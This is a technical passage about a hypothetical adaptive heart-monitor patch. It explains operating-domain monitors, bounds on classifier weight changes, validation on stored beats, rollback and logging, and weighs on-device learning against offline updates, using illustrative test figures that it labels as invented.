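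A hypothetical chest patch records the heart's electrical signal and labels each beat as normal or ventricular. Ventricular beats start in the heart's lower chambers, and frequent ones can be a sign of disease. A frozen network reduces each beat to 128 one-byte features, and a final classifier turns these into a score for each label. Only the classifier, which has 258 parameters (about 1 kB at 32 bits each), may adapt. The design is common, but the patch's test results are invented.

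**An operating domain with a monitor.** The developer first defines the conditions in which the device may work. For the patch, these might be an adult wearer without a pacemaker, good electrode contact and a heart rate between 30 and 220 beats a minute. EASA expects such definitions for both the whole system and its machine-learning part but gives developers little further help, so *Formulating a Learning Assurance-Based Framework for AI-Based Systems in Aviation* (2026) proposes a standard table for them.

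Software then checks whatever it can measure. When the patch is outside its domain, it reports that it has no reading and doesn't learn. Contact and heart rate are easy to check, but a doctor has to confirm that the wearer has no pacemaker. Checking images requires a learned detector. Iqbal (2023), in *A TinyML-enabled approach to embed Machine Learning in Avionics Control Systems*, defined a domain of aeroplanes seen at close range in various weather and light, and treated distant aeroplanes as outside it. A small detector follows each layer of the network, so the device can stop computing as soon as one detector rejects the image.

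**Limits on change.** For a final classifier, a limit on the weights gives a guarantee about the answers. Let d be the ventricular score minus the normal score, and let h be the list of features, with one extra entry for the constant, scaled to length 1. If an update changes the difference between the two classes' weights by Δ, then

|change in d| = |Δ · h| ≤ ‖Δ‖

If the device keeps ‖Δ‖ below 2, no update can move d by more than 2. A d of 2 corresponds to 88% confidence, so every beat that the factory classifier labels with more than 88% confidence keeps its label. But this also prevents the update from correcting confident mistakes, which domain shift often causes.

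The device has to measure Δ from the factory weights. If it measured from the previous version, a limit of 0.2 per update would allow a total change of more than 10 after a year of weekly updates. Limiting changes to earlier layers gives no such simple guarantee, because later layers can amplify those changes. A penalty on changing important weights, such as DIRA's, discourages large changes but does not prevent them.

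**Tests on stored samples.** Before an update takes effect, the device tests it on labelled examples from the developer. The patch stores 200 normal and 200 ventricular beats from other people. Because the feature-extracting layers never change, the patch can store each beat as 128 bytes of features instead of a raw signal.

Small test sets give weak evidence about rare errors. If a classifier misses none of n ventricular beats, its true miss rate could still be as high as about 3/n (at 95% confidence), or 1.5% for 200 beats. Showing that the rate is below 0.1% would take about 3,000 beats, which would occupy 384 kB of flash. Repeated testing also gives bad updates more chances to pass. If each bad update had a 5% chance of passing and the device produced one every week, the chance that at least one passed within a year would be 93%, assuming independent results.

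Testing the classifier on the stored beats can show that it has forgotten something. To check whether it now works well for its wearer, the device also needs correct labels for some of the wearer's own recordings.

**Rollback.** The device writes each new version of the patch to a second slot in flash, verifies the copy and only then switches to it, so the version in use stays intact if the battery dies partway through. The factory version stays in a third, read-only slot.

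Each log entry records what triggered the update, the test results, the decision and the weights. EASA wants AI systems to record data for continuous safety monitoring and accident investigation. An investigator can't work out why an adaptive device missed an alarm without knowing which weights it had at the time.

### One update accepted, one rejected

Suppose the wearer moves the patch lower on the chest, where the signal is weaker, and the current classifier begins to label some normal beats as ventricular.

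1. The average features move away from their usual values, and the shift detector starts the procedure.
2. The monitor confirms good contact and a plausible heart rate. If an electrode had come loose, the patch would ask the wearer to reattach it instead of adapting.
3. The current classifier keeps running while the patch collects 200 beats, which takes about three minutes.
4. The patch trains a copy of the classifier on these beats with pseudo-labels, and scales the change back if it exceeds the limit of 2.
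5. It tests the copy on the 400 stored beats. A failure ends the procedure.
6. The wearer's phone sends 100 other beats to a clinician, who labels them. The copy has to get at least five more right than the current classifier.
7. The patch installs the copy and writes the log entry. For the next day it runs both versions, and it switches back if they disagree much more often than they did on the clinician's 100 beats.

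Two months later, the wearer develops frequent ventricular beats with an unusual shape. These change the average features too, so the procedure starts again. The classifier labels many of the new beats as normal, with low confidence, and training on those pseudo-labels reinforces the error.

| | Requirement | Factory version | First update | Second update |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stored ventricular beats detected, of 200 | at least 194 | 196 | 195 | 181 |
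| Stored normal beats called ventricular, of 200 | at most 8 | 4 | 5 | 3 |
| Wearer's checked beats correct, of 100 | 5 more than before | 84 | 95 | not tested |
| Decision | | | accepted | rejected |

The second update never runs, so there is nothing to roll back. The patch should still report the rejection, because the shift it detected was the illness. The main danger of a health monitor that adapts to its wearer is that it can learn to treat a disease as the wearer's normal state.

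The stored beats could have missed the problem if the wearer's new beats had resembled none of the 200 ventricular ones. The update might then have passed with a score of 195, and only the clinician's labels would have stopped it. Even the accepted update missed five of the 200 beats, or 2.5%, and its true miss rate could be about 5%. A manufacturer with a large test set could estimate that rate far more precisely before releasing an ordinary update.

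### What the safeguards cost

For a classifier this small, the safeguards need little memory beyond the stored test beats and the logs:

| Safeguard | Memory | Computation |
|---|---|---|
| Factory version and two update slots | 3 kB of flash | none until a switch |
| Copy in training and its gradient | 2 kB of RAM | a few passes over 200 beats |
| 200 new beats | 26 kB of RAM | runs alongside normal use |
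| 400 stored beats | 51 kB of flash | about 100,000 multiplications per test |
| Log of weekly updates for a year | about 57 kB of flash | negligible |
| Running two versions for a day | 1 kB of RAM | 256 extra multiplications per beat |

These safeguards need much more memory and computation if the whole network is allowed to change. For a network of 60,000 one-byte weights, each saved version takes 60 kB, and a year of weekly versions takes 3.1 MB, more flash than many microcontrollers have. The stored beats have to be raw signals, because their features change with every update. Each test then runs the full network 400 times, which takes 8 seconds at 20 ms per run, and comparing two versions doubles the computation for every beat. These requirements are another reason to adapt only a small part of the network, even if the device has enough memory to train all of it.

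### Should the device learn at all?

The main argument for allowing only offline updates is that they can be tested more thoroughly. A developer can run a new version on the full test set, investigate individual failures and try again before anyone depends on it. The whole fleet then runs the same network, so an error on one device can alert the developer to a problem on the others. An adaptive device has only a few hundred stored examples to test against, and nobody is there to notice an odd result. The argument is stronger because several adaptation methods collapsed on realistic video.

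A developer who knows that conditions will change and still ships a frozen network is accepting predictable errors. Under the reasoning of ISO 21448, such a known weakness is a hazard that needs treatment. In a thesis written with the vehicle supplier ZF, *A Concept for Deployment and Evaluation of Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (2023), Schutera argues that finishing a perception system before launch is neither economical nor realistic, so systems must expand gradually into new conditions. Yet a change often triggers complete retraining and validation. Testing makes the new version safer, but the old version keeps making errors in the meantime.

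A connection to a server would resolve much of this disagreement. The patch could send its recordings through the phone to the server, which could train a personal classifier, test it on thousands of beats and return 1 kB of weights. The manufacturer could then test every version of the wearer's model offline. This exposes health data to the manufacturer, and 10,000 wearers would still need 10,000 models, but the tests would be much stronger than any the patch could run.

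If a device has no connection but its developer can foresee the changes it will face, the developer can prepare several sets of weights and have them tested before approval, along with the procedure for choosing among them. Learning on the device is hardest to avoid when it has no connection and nobody can foresee the change, as with differences between people's bodies or a sensor that ages unpredictably.

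Whether to let a device adapt depends on what happens if it stops producing output. A heart monitor used for routine screening can display a message that it has no reading and that the wearer should see a doctor, so a frozen network with good failure detection is probably safer than one that adapts without labels. A drone that needs its vision to land can't switch it off in flight, so a small, reversible correction may be less dangerous than continuing with a network that is known to be failing.
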